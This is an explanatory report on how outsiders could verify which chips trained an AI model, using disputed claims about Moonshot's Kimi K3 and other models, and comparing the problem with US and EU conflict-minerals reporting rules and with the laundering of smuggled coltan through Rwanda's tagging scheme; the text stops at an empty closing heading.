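# Verifying which hardware trained an AI model, with lessons from conflict minerals and diamonds

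## What does it mean to say which chips trained a model?

A compute provenance claim states what kind of chips trained a given AI model, how many there were, where they were located and who controlled them. Developers usually make such claims in the technical reports they publish with their models, and governments and competitors sometimes make conflicting ones. The accuracy of these claims can matter a great deal because the United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips, and some researchers want states to agree on rules for large training runs. Outsiders have had few ways to check them.

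In July 2025, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K2 model on a cluster of Nvidia H800 chips. *Kimi K2.5* named the same chip for the next version. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed competitively with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The US bars sales of the GB300 to Chinese firms. Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses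 Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

Bloomberg's sources gave another account of K3, according to The Next Web's summary of the Bloomberg story. They said it was trained on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud and identified them as H200s, an older type than the GB300. Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement, and it declined to name the chips. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company also had access to the newer chips through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether Moonshot rented or bought them. Kratsios and Bloomberg's sources could all be right. To see how, we have to break the claim "these chips trained this model" into its parts.

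### Chips, weights and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, the main work in building and running a large model. Nvidia sells its chips in generations. Hopper includes the H100, H200 and H800. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which join Blackwell chips to a general-purpose processor. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with US export restrictions, but in 2023 the US banned its export to China too. The South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owns it had built up a stockpile by then. An H800 in a Chinese data centre may therefore have been bought lawfully or smuggled, depending on when it arrived.

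A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion of them, and K3 has 2.8 trillion (Kimi, 2026). Before training, a program fills the file with random starting weights. The chips then pass text through the model in batches, measure how badly it predicts each next piece of text, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in batches of 67 million, which took roughly 230,000 rounds of adjustment. It then trained the model further on worked examples and graded tasks. The training run is the whole computation, from starting weights to finished model.

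No single chip could do this, because K2's weights and the running totals of the corrections to them took up about 6 terabytes of chip memory. Moonshot spread them over groups of 256 chips, eight to a machine. In a large run, many chips work on different parts of a batch and pool their results before the next round, which mixes all their work into one set of numbers. The finished file does not list the chips that took part, although Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, found traces of Blackwell in K3's starting weights.

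### Five links

For a compute provenance claim to be true in full, five things have to hold. Each can fail while the others stand.

1. Identity: the chip is genuine, and is the type its owner names.
2. Custody: it stood in a known place, under a known owner, at the time in question.
3. Workload: a given program, with given data, ran on it.
4. Output: that program produced these weights, and not some other model's.
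5. Completeness: no other chips contributed.

Alibaba's denial concerned identity alone. It disputed the type of chip and let the arrangement stand.

Custody is complicated in the Moonshot case. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers, seen by Bloomberg, for a deal in which Moonshot rents 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). The servers' owner is Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that distributes drones, according to its website. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy the servers, and pledged them and the Moonshot contract as security. It bought them from a company that deals mainly in alcoholic drinks, and the papers do not show where that company got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin.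 After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records.

Even if the papers are accurate, they would help establish the chips' identity and custody, but not how K3 was trained. The parties signed in August, after Moonshot had released K3 in July. The deal also covers only 256 chips, assuming the usual eight per server, while Unemployment Labs puts K3's run at 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells. People can easily mistake evidence that a company had certain chips for evidence that it used them to train a particular model.

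Even a company that certainly used a chip may have used it for something other than training the model in question, such as testing designs, answering customers' queries or training models that it never released. Kratsios allowed for this by saying "likely". Repeating the training would be expensive and would not settle the question, because identical code and data can yield different weights on different runs, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. An auditor who receives the weights, the code and the data therefore still cannot be sure that the weights came from that code and data.

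Completeness is the hardest link to define and to establish. Moonshot used an earlier model, K1.5, and several in-house specialist models to generate candidate answers for K2's training examples. It also used a language model to rephrase parts of the training text, and tested its training method on a smaller model of 53 billion parameters before the full run. All of this took chips, and the sentence about the H800 cluster does not obviously cover any of it. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot built K3 by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of Anthropic's model. If so, a complete account might have to include the chips that produced those outputs, which Moonshot never held. Anyone making a provenance claim has to state whether it covers only the final run or also the experiments and the generated data, but most public claims leave this unclear.

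Evidence for identity, custody, workload and output can build up chip by chip, but no amount of evidence about the chips a developer has declared can rule out undeclared ones.

### Disclosures that outsiders could not check

DeepSeek gave unusually full figures for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. It reported using 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out to about 57 days. Outsiders could at least check whether this was plausible. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the active parameters times the training tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses on any one token, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 37 billion of its 671 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Unemployment Labs, assuming that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed for two to three months, estimated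 that the training needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them.

So the number is consistent, but the check tests only quantity. Any other collection of chips with the same total speed would also pass, such as fewer Blackwells or a mixture. The check doesn't show who had custody of the chips, and it would detect undeclared chips only if they had done a large share of the work.

Moonshot disclosed less about K2. The Kimi Team described the type of chip and the wiring between machines in some detail, but did not say how many chips it used or where they were. Its software could run on any multiple of 32 machines, which means any multiple of 256 chips. By the same arithmetic, K2's main training needed around 2.4 million H800-hours. It would have taken about thirteen months on 256 chips or seven weeks on 2,048, and the disclosure is compatible with both.

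Meituan, a Chinese consumer-internet company, made a different kind of claim in June 2026, that it had trained its model LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a large block of chips wired to act as one machine, so the phrase identifies neither a manufacturer nor a product. Fortune (2026) reported that the chips were Chinese-made. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and an analyst quoted by the magazine thought that nobody could have imagined Meituan training a model of that size on Chinese chips when Washington introduced its broad export controls in October 2022. The word "entirely" makes this a claim about completeness, that no other chips were used, and nobody outside the company could confirm it at the time. The incentive to misreport also differs from Moonshot's. A developer with barred chips has a reason to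 name lawful ones, while a developer eager to show that it can do without American suppliers has a reason to leave out any American chips it used. There is no sign that Meituan did this.

Accusations are no easier to check than disclosures. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove the technical indicators that might reveal this. The official declined to say how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). People outside the company and the intelligence services could only weigh one unsupported statement against another.

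### Who needs the answer

Export-control agencies care most about custody, because the law often depends on it. For most of 2026, a Chinese company that bought Blackwells without a licence was violating US rules, while one that rented time on the same chips abroad generally was not. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described Moonshot looking for such a rental in early November. Later that month Washington announced a rule to restrict remote access, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. To enforce a rule on remote use, an agency has to know who is sending work to a chip, as well as where the chip is and who owns it. Beijing has an interest too, since Ferreira (2026), in *China's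 Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported that Moonshot had got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls.

States that signed an agreement on AI would need all five links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. It divides the checking into two parts. For declared computing, inspectors would verify that models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they would verify that known data centres are fully accounted for and that there are no hidden ones, which is completeness on a national scale. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

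Buyers of AI systems are usually more interested in a model's data and behaviour than in its chips, but they face the same obstacle. Aguirre and Millet wanted each model to carry a "bill of materials" recording its data, code and computing power, and observed that such a document is of little use if it relies on the provider's word. When a bank or hospital asks whether the model it is about to install came from the process the provider advertised, it is asking about workload and output.

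For rival developers and their investors, the claim is evidence of how efficiently Moonshot trains its models. Matching the leading American models with Hopper chips would mean it had found a cheaper way to train, while doing so with thousands of Blackwells would be a more ordinary achievement. K3's release set off a fall in technology shares while Moonshot was raising money in a round of up to $50 billion, so many people were acting on a guess about which chips it had used.

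### Why compare chips with minerals?

Other industries have had to prove where things come from for much longer, and have terms for it. Provenance is the origin and history of an item. A chain of custody is the record of everyone who held it between its origin and its last user. Certification is a third party's signed assurance that an item or a company meets a stated standard. Tin, tantalum, tungsten, gold and diamonds are a useful comparison because their final buyers face much the same difficulty as someone examining a file of model weights. Smelting mixes metal from many mines into one product, as training combines the work of many chips into one model, and neither the ingot nor the file comes with a list of its sources. Buyers depend on paperwork from people who profit when it shows no problems. Governments and companies have run schemes to address this for two decades, and smugglers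 have learned how to beat them, whereas the equivalent schemes for AI chips are mostly proposals. Chips should be easier to trace in one respect, since a few companies make them and each can carry a serial number or a secret key. But a smelter uses up its ore, so an inspector can weigh what goes in against what comes out, while chips are harder to account for because they can be reused the same day to train another model for a customer in a different country.

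## What did mandatory reporting on conflict minerals achieve?

For more than twenty years, armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have made money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, often by charging miners for access to the mines. Tantalum is used in the capacitors in phones and computers, tin in solder, tungsten in cutting tools, and gold in jewellery and electronics. In 2010 the US Congress tried to cut off the armed groups' income from the metals. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law, required companies that use the four metals to find out where they came from and publish what they learned. *No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026) calls this the world's first mandatory due diligence policy for supply chains. Due diligence here means the inquiries a company makes to find and reduce risks among its suppliers.

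Under Section 1502, companies could still buy Congolese metal. Congress relied on publicity, expecting campaigners, investors and customers to read the reports and press companies with doubtful suppliers to find new ones. A comparable law on AI would let developers train on any chips, as long as they reported which ones.

### What the rule asks of a company

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, wrote the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies first filed in 2014. The rule covers Congo and the nine countries that bordered it at the time, so that smugglers could not evade it by carrying ore across a border. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the rule's steps in *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of the evaluations that Congress ordered.

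1. The company decides whether any product it makes, or pays someone else to make, needs one of the four metals in order to work or to be produced.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The SEC prescribes no method, but the inquiry has to be in good faith and reasonably designed.
3. If the company then has reason to believe that some of the metal came from the ten countries, and not from scrap, it carries out due diligence on the source and the chain of custody. It has to follow a recognised framework, and nearly every company uses one from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
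4. It describes its inquiry and findings on Form SD, a short public filing. If the due diligence leaves it with the same suspicion, it attaches a longer conflict minerals report.
5. An independent auditor examines that report.

The rule lets companies use other people's statements as evidence at almost every step. A company satisfies the second step if it obtains "reasonably reliable representations" about which plants processed its metal and where the ore came from. It may accept a plant's statements if a recognised industry group has designated that plant conflict-free.

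The auditor gives an opinion only on whether the company designed its procedures according to the framework and whether it carried out the procedures it describes, not on whether the metal funded a militia. A company could therefore pass by truthfully describing an inquiry that found nothing. An AI developer could likewise pass such an audit by accurately describing how it had asked its cloud providers about their chips, whatever they had answered.

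### The court ruling and the enforcement relief

Under the original rule, a company that could not show that the metals in a product had financed no armed group also had to state, in its filing and on its website, that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but found that the compulsory statement violated the First Amendment right to free speech.

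Two weeks later, SEC staff announced that companies did not have to label their products, and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". GAO counted only seven audits among the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, and found the label in none of the 100 filings it read closely. The court had objected only to some words on a website, but as a result the rule lost its only mandatory outside check.

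In 2017, after the final judgment, the SEC's staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the due diligence and the conflict minerals report. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, confirms that this relief still applies. Companies must still make the country-of-origin inquiry and file Form SD, so Moreau-Kastler overstates the change in writing that the Trump administration repealed mandatory reporting in 2017. The relief also doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could start enforcing the full rule again.

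The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market may explain part of the fall. People in the industry told GAO that some companies no longer expected the SEC to punish them. Still, an estimated 94% of the 2023 filers did due diligence, six years after SEC staff had said they would not insist on it. One industry source attributed this to market pressure and the fear of losing business. Large customers had written the requirement into their own policies for suppliers, so it no longer depended entirely on the SEC.

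### Why companies trace to the smelter

A phone maker that wants to know where its tantalum was mined has to trace it back through many companies. Miners, who mostly dig by hand, sell to traders, who sell to exporters, who supply a smelter or refiner. The metal then passes through makers of powder, capacitors and circuit boards. One industry source told GAO that a company may deal with about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and others described components that go back and forth between two or three factories before moving on.

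These paths converge at the smelter. A limited number of plants process the world's ore, and GAO has called them a "choke point". Most large-scale processing happens in Asia, and very few of the plants are in central Africa. The smelter is also the last place where anyone can tell one country's ore from another's. Manufacturers therefore try to learn which smelters they depend on, and industry programmes audit what those smelters buy. Other schemes trace ore from mine to smelter by tagging the bags, a method that smugglers have learned to abuse.

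To find the smelters, a manufacturer sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire. It then compares the smelters they name with a list of plants that have passed an audit, such as the one kept by the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. The questionnaire works rather badly. In the 2023 filings, an estimated 42% of the companies that ran a survey reported that some suppliers had not replied, and 43% of all filers reported incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to take part because they do not manufacture anything. Other suppliers listed every smelter for their whole product range, including products the customer had never bought.

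A company with a complete list of its smelters would still not know which countries its minerals came from. Smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, so some audit programmes publish only a risk category for each plant, and others publish one combined list of the countries that all their plants buy from. A manufacturer may know that its tin came from a smelter that passed its audit, but not whether the tin is Congolese or Indonesian.

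The reports did show who the smelters are. Before the rule, the OECD and the US authorities had publicly identified only about 180 plants that process tin, tantalum and tungsten. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) counts 1,041 that at least ten regulated companies had named after the first years of reporting, including 812 outside the United States and the European Union. The comparison is rough, because the count depends on that threshold and the names come from companies' own reports, not from inspections. The full list, taken from the 739 companies that gave details of their suppliers, has 2,349 names. Still, anyone can now look up which plants stand between the mines and the electronics industry, which was not possible in 2010. China has 30% to 39% of the reported suppliers, depending on the metal, and the United States 9% to 12%.

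AI also has choke points, because few companies make the chips and few sites can hold thousands of them. A reporting rule might be worth having just to map these choke points, even if individual developers gave poor answers.

### What companies could say about their metals

GAO reviewed the filings of a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023. Its percentages are therefore estimates for all filers, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

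After the initial inquiry, 47% of companies said their metals might have come from the ten countries, 15% said they had not, and 1% said everything was scrap. Another 33% could not tell, and the rest gave no clear answer. In total, 63% could reach a preliminary view, up from 49% in 2015. Progress has been uneven, as the figure was 66% in 2021 and 51% in 2022.

Companies gave less definite answers when they investigated further. Of those that conducted due diligence, 62% reported that they could not determine whether their metals came from the ten countries. A third said the metals might have come from there, and none could rule it out. Only 15% said they could tell whether their metals had financed armed groups, and all of these said the metals had not. These answers seem inconsistent with conditions at the mines. Between 2021 and 2023, the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian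 research institute, visited 829 sites in eastern Congo. It found militias, army units or armed criminal networks interfering at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of the gold sites.

The companies may have been telling the truth. In a letter asking President Trump to end the rule, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) pointed out that the Department of Commerce could not determine whether the world's smelters were financing armed groups either. But the rule does not penalize companies for saying they could not determine the origin, while a company that reports a link to a militia risks a scandal. If a law on compute provenance also accepted "unknown" without penalty, developers would have little reason to find out more.

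According to the letter, compliance took $709 million and six million hours of staff time, figures that the Wall Street Journal published in 2015. The SEC had expected the first round to cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Moreau-Kastler compared regulated companies with others in the same sectors and found that the regulated companies' administrative costs per dollar of sales rose by 4.2%. Moreau-Kastler converts this to about $30,000 a year for an average company, but that looks far too low, because the calculation uses total administrative costs of about $1.1 million and the regulated companies had average sales of more than $5 billion.

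### What happened to the trade

The law changed what people bought even though the reports were poor. Using trade records from 152 exporting countries for 2006 to 2017, Moreau-Kastler compared exports before and after the law, between regulated countries and other producers, and between regulated metals and other minerals such as copper and cobalt, all at once. Fighting or bad roads that held back all Congolese mining would also have reduced copper exports, and a fall in world demand for tin would also have reduced Indonesia's sales. Moreau-Kastler attributes the remaining fall in the regulated countries' exports of the regulated metals to the law. The analysis leaves out gold because Switzerland, the main trading centre, did not fully report its gold trade before 2012.

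Exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbours fell by 76.5%, about as much as if importers had imposed an extra 25% tariff. The fall extended well beyond sales to the United States because smelters worldwide wanted to keep American customers. Other producers of the three metals exported 22% more.

A mining ban may have exaggerated the estimate. Just after Congress passed the law, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces, from September 2010 to March 2011. Copper and cobalt come largely from the south of the country, so a comparison with them would not remove the effect of the ban. But the ban lasted only six months, so it can hardly explain a fall that lasted years.

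Some of the trade shifted to routes through "legal havens", the paper's term for the quarter of the world's jurisdictions with the most opaque laws, judged by bank secrecy, anonymous companies, weak domestic controls and poor cooperation with foreign investigators. They include Hong Kong, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, Malaysia and Thailand. A trader can set up a shell company in one of them, buy ore cheaply in central Africa and resell it as the product of another country. In Dubai, the recorded origin of a metal is the last country it passed through. In 2013, United Nations investigators traced a dealer in Congolese tantalum ore to a letter-box address in Hong Kong, but could not find out who owned the firm or who its customers were.

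Moreau-Kastler attributes 18% of the fall in exports to this kind of avoidance. A few months earlier, Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin had estimated 24%, so the exact share depends on the model. After 2010 the havens also sent more of the three metals to countries where American companies' smelters are, which suggests that some of the ore ended up in the products the law was meant to clean up. These findings come from national trade statistics. Nobody tracked individual shipments, and the figures don't show whether ore came from a militia or an honest miner. They also miss smuggling from Congo into Rwanda, because the law covers both countries.

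World prices of tantalum and tungsten rose to two or three times their 2009 level after the law passed, while local prices in the regulated countries dropped by 16.45%, according to Moreau-Kastler. Anyone who could disguise the origin of a shipment earned the difference, which explains much of the appeal of doing so.

Many companies obeyed the law by no longer buying minerals from the region. Checking individual mines was expensive, and companies that bought from another continent didn't have to do it. A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the market had become "Africa-free" instead of conflict-free. Miners at sites with no armed groups also lost their customers. Honest data centres could lose customers in a similar way if buyers of computing time avoided whole countries with a reputation for smuggling AI chips.

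### Violence and the miners

Congress wanted the law to reduce fighting, but GAO found no evidence that it did. Its economists compared the territories of eastern Congo that the law was most likely to affect with those less likely to be affected, using monthly data from July 2004 to December 2022 and controlling for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and lasting differences between places. They found no reduction in the number of violent events or the likelihood of one.

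Violence increased around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the likelihood of a violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the six years before the law. Armed groups appear to have moved to gold because it could still be sold. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other metals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC's rule does not cover. A separate comparison found no effect on violence in the neighbouring countries.

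Several academic studies that GAO cites reached similar conclusions. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in 2017 that the law made looting and attacks on civilians more likely in its first years. They suggest that groups driven away from the mines robbed villages to replace the lost income. Jeffrey Bloem estimated in 2023 that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict up to 2016. Bloem also found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers had visited between 2009 and 2017. Bloem thinks some men joined militias because they had lost their jobs.

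The SEC rejected much of this. It told GAO that the statistics were flawed and could not show causation, that the report left out studies that reached different conclusions, and that it blamed the SEC's rule for effects of the act itself. GAO replied that it had followed four peer-reviewed studies. It also changed its model to address some of the criticisms and tested whether a wave of violence that began in 2017 was driving the results, but the results stayed much the same.

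The SEC's complaint about blame has some merit. GAO counted everything after July 2010 as an effect of the rule, because companies and governments reacted as soon as the act passed. That period includes the Congolese mining ban and two years in which nobody knew what the SEC would require. A 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues, which GAO also cites, examined what changed once companies began filing in 2014. The probability of conflict fell in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but rose in those with an average number of gold mines. The sudden loss of buyers may therefore have caused much of the early harm, and the later reporting and tracing may have done some good at the mines they covered. A 2017 State Department cable also reported fewer armed men around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but no less conflict around gold.

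The overall effect on miners is harder to determine. A 2014 Washington Post investigation, quoted by the House Financial Services Committee, found that the law had pushed millions of miners and their relatives deeper into poverty. The investigation relied on interviews and visits to four large mining areas rather than a survey, but its finding is consistent with the fall in local prices and in the number of mine workers. In a 2020 study, households in communities with tracing schemes reported less trouble from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin say nobody yet knows how much of the lost income would have gone to armed groups and how much to families.

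Even a perfect tracing system might not have stopped the war, because armed groups make money from more than minerals. They also profit from roadblocks, timber, kidnapping and taxes on crops. The rebel group M23 made about $27,000 a month from people carrying goods through a single crossing into Uganda, according to UN investigators. Experts told GAO that they would not have expected the rule alone to reduce violence much. Companies could therefore succeed in finding out where their metal comes from without violence falling much, so their filings are better evidence of whether they can.

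### Repeal efforts and the European version

Opponents in Washington now want to end the reporting. A repeal bill, *H. R. 7085* (2026), has passed through committee in the U.S. House of Representatives. NAM, the manufacturers' association that won the 2014 ruling, has asked the administration to use a clause that lets the president end the requirement once armed groups no longer take part in the mineral trade or profit from it. In June 2024, UN investigators reported that M23 and other groups still controlled the trade in part of North Kivu. As an alternative, the House Financial Services Committee asks for a national security waiver, arguing that the rule has driven American firms out and left the region's minerals to China.

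The European Union adopted its own regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in January 2021. It covers the same four metals as the American rule but differs in two main ways. First, the duty falls on importers of the ores and metals, who are much closer to the smelter than phone makers are and have fewer tiers of suppliers to question. The drawback is that the regulation doesn't cover metal inside imported phones. Second, it applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world, while the American rule applies to a fixed list of ten countries. An importer therefore gains less by switching from central Africa to another troubled region, and a false certificate of origin is of little use unless it names a peaceful area.

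## How does smuggled ore acquire clean papers?

Smelters that want to know which mine their ore came from usually rely on numbered tags. The best-known tagging scheme in central Africa is ITSCI, the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative, which covers tin, tantalum and tungsten ores. Traders and smelters set it up around 2010, and until early 2025 every major Rwandan exporter of coltan (tantalum ore) belonged to it. Investigators have since gathered evidence that coltan from rebel-held mines in Congo leaves Rwanda in bags with genuine ITSCI tags.

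### From the mine to the smelter

A bag of coltan goes through six stages, and a false statement can enter at each of them.

1. Mine validation: inspectors judge whether armed groups are present at a mine and how much ore it can produce. The judgement goes out of date if fighters arrive later, and an estimate of output that is too high entitles the mine to more tags than its own ore needs.
2. Tag: a government agent weighs each bag and fastens a uniquely numbered tag to it. In Rwanda the agents work for the state mining board. Nothing about the number depends on the ore, so an agent can put a genuine tag on a bag from anywhere.
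3. Logbook: the agent writes down the tag number, the weight, the date and the mine. Later buyers have no other record of where the ore came from, and the agent may name a mine that never produced it.
4. Trader: traders buy from several mines, clean and combine the ore, and put it in new bags. An agent attaches new tags and notes which old ones they replace. Smuggled ore can join the pile here as long as the total weight stays believable.
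5. Exporter: the exporter assembles a shipment and usually has a laboratory measure its tantalum content. A company that buys untagged ore at this stage needs someone to supply tags and matching entries after the fact.
6. Smelter: the smelter compares the paperwork with the shipment, and an auditor later reviews the smelter's procedures. Neither of them saw the ore leave the ground.

In a reply to its critics, ITSCI (2026) says it issues tags every two weeks based on how much each mine can plausibly produce. In principle this is a mass balance, a check that no more ore leaves a stage than entered it. A mine that can dig two tonnes in two weeks gets tags for about two tonnes, so it can't launder twenty. The check fails if the estimate is too high, or if the mine digs less than estimated and passes on the spare tags.

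### Rubaya's coltan

The mines around Rubaya, a town in Congo's North Kivu province, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. Bintou Keita, then head of the UN mission in Congo, gave the Security Council that figure, according to Legalbrief's *Rebels criminally laundering valuable minerals, UN hears*. M23, which fights alongside Rwandan troops, captured the mines in April 2024. ITSCI had stopped tagging ore in Rubaya in December 2023, so nobody could legitimately export it.

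*Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, describes traders who pay M23 $4 a kilo and the Rwandan government another $3. They show the receipt at roadblocks and the border. UN experts put M23's income from Rubaya at $800,000 a month, which roughly matches the other figures. At $4 a kilo, the 120 tonnes that the experts estimate are smuggled each month would bring in $480,000, and the Security Council heard that a separate tax on production raised around $300,000.

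Smugglers used to carry coltan from Congo into Rwanda at lightly guarded places. After M23 took the border city of Goma in January 2025, much of the coltan began to pass through the main crossing, where Global Witness saw Rwandan officials recording loads from Congo. Traders usually take it to Kigali, Rwanda's capital, where exporters buy it. One smuggler said a company there tags the ore "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan".

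M23 also stole ore that already had tags. The UN Group of Experts on the DRC found in its *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2025) that M23 fighters looted more than 500 tons of tagged and untagged minerals from exporters' warehouses, and videos show them pulling the tags off. ITSCI immediately cancelled the tags and logbooks. This stopped anyone from reusing the numbers, but it couldn't help buyers identify the stolen ore once the tags were gone. The experts found that the ore went to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production.

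Most of the coltan leaves Rwanda through trading firms in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and Luxembourg. Global Witness identified eight smelters, six of them in China, that processed most of it between 2023 and September 2025. All eight passed audits under the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process in 2024 or 2025. Auditors are supposed to consider whether a mine could have produced the ore a smelter bought, but they usually don't know how much other smelters bought from the same mine. If a mine can produce ten tonnes a month and sells eight to each of three smelters, each purchase looks plausible to its auditor, even though the total is 24 tonnes. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness links to Rubaya.

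### How strong is the evidence?

The most direct evidence comes from people in the trade. Traders and smugglers told Global Witness that at least five of Rwanda's seven largest coltan exporters bought ore from Rubaya. The seven companies shipped almost 85% of the country's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Four traders said they had sold to one exporter, Kanzamin. A Kanzamin employee confirmed this and said the company had set up a small laboratory in Rubaya to measure the ore. Five traders named another exporter, African Panther Resources. When Global Witness posed as a trader from Rubaya, two companies offered to buy the ore and help get it over the border.

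These sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to damage a competitor or exaggerate their own importance. But they were admitting to a crime, and several gave matching accounts of the same buyers. The undercover offers are weaker evidence because they show only that a company was willing to buy smuggled ore, not that it had. The UN experts also relied on witnesses, explaining that few documents in this war definitively prove illicit trade. They separately named Boss Mining Solution, one of the five, using customs data as well as interviews. Amnesty International reported in September 2026 that M23 had trafficked coltan to Rwanda, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

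None of this shows how much of an exporter's ore came from Rubaya, so investigators turn to trade figures for quantities. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose more than two and a half times between 2021 and 2025, and foreign customs offices recorded even more arriving. The figures below come from ITSCI or are calculated from the yearly changes it published.

| Coltan from Rwanda, in tonnes | 2024 | 2025 |
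|---|---|---|
| Exports with ITSCI tags | 2,354 | 2,038 |
| Official Rwandan exports | about 2,400 | about 2,600 |
| Imports that other countries recorded | 2,909 | 3,264 |

Almost all of Rwanda's official exports in 2024 had ITSCI tags, so any Rubaya ore among them almost certainly had tags too. Other countries recorded importing about 500 tonnes more from Rwanda than it said it had exported. Global Witness takes this gap as a sign that some coltan was also smuggled out of Rwanda, though shipping delays and different customs practices could explain part of it. In 2025 the tagged volume fell while official exports and the imports recorded by other countries rose, so that year's growth was outside ITSCI.

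ITSCI disputes the UN estimate of 120 tonnes a month because tagged exports rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024, whereas eight months at the UN's rate would have added 960. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 captured the mines, so the new ore need not have added to the previous total. Both arguments are reasonable, and the export totals can't show which is right. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) gives a much lower minimum from the UN experts, 150 tonnes for all of 2024. Global Witness estimates that 1,400 tonnes or more were smuggled in the first year, but that is about twelve times the monthly estimate, so it probably isn't an independent measurement.

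The experts also estimated one week's tonnage by counting vehicles. In late March 2025, nine trucks and three smaller vehicles crossed from Goma with Rubaya minerals. At 20 tons per truck and 5 per smaller vehicle, they would have carried 195 tons. The count may well be right, but the total assumes that every vehicle was full, and one busy week is a poor basis for estimating a year's tonnage.

Estimates of what Rwanda can produce are stronger evidence. The Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, put annual output of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore at 8,000 to 9,000 tons. The UN experts found that the national statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's own records all contradicted this. Even if the board is right, Rwanda's official exports of the three minerals exceeded its estimate, at 13,295 tonnes in 2025 and nearly 10,000 the year before. Some of the excess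 may be legitimate, because the export figures seem to include tin metal from a Rwandan smelter, which could have used imported ore. Rwanda doesn't publish output for each mine, so outsiders can't trace the discrepancy to particular mines.

Global Witness also saw a laboratory result that put one sample's tantalum grade at over 41%, much higher than is typical for Rwandan ore. The laboratory declined to comment. One sample proves little about the trade, but it shows that a routine measurement can flag suspicious ore even when the paperwork looks in order.

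The case that Rubaya coltan enters Rwanda's exports is therefore strong, but the tonnages are rough estimates, and no public evidence traces a particular bag from the mine to a smelter.

### The replies

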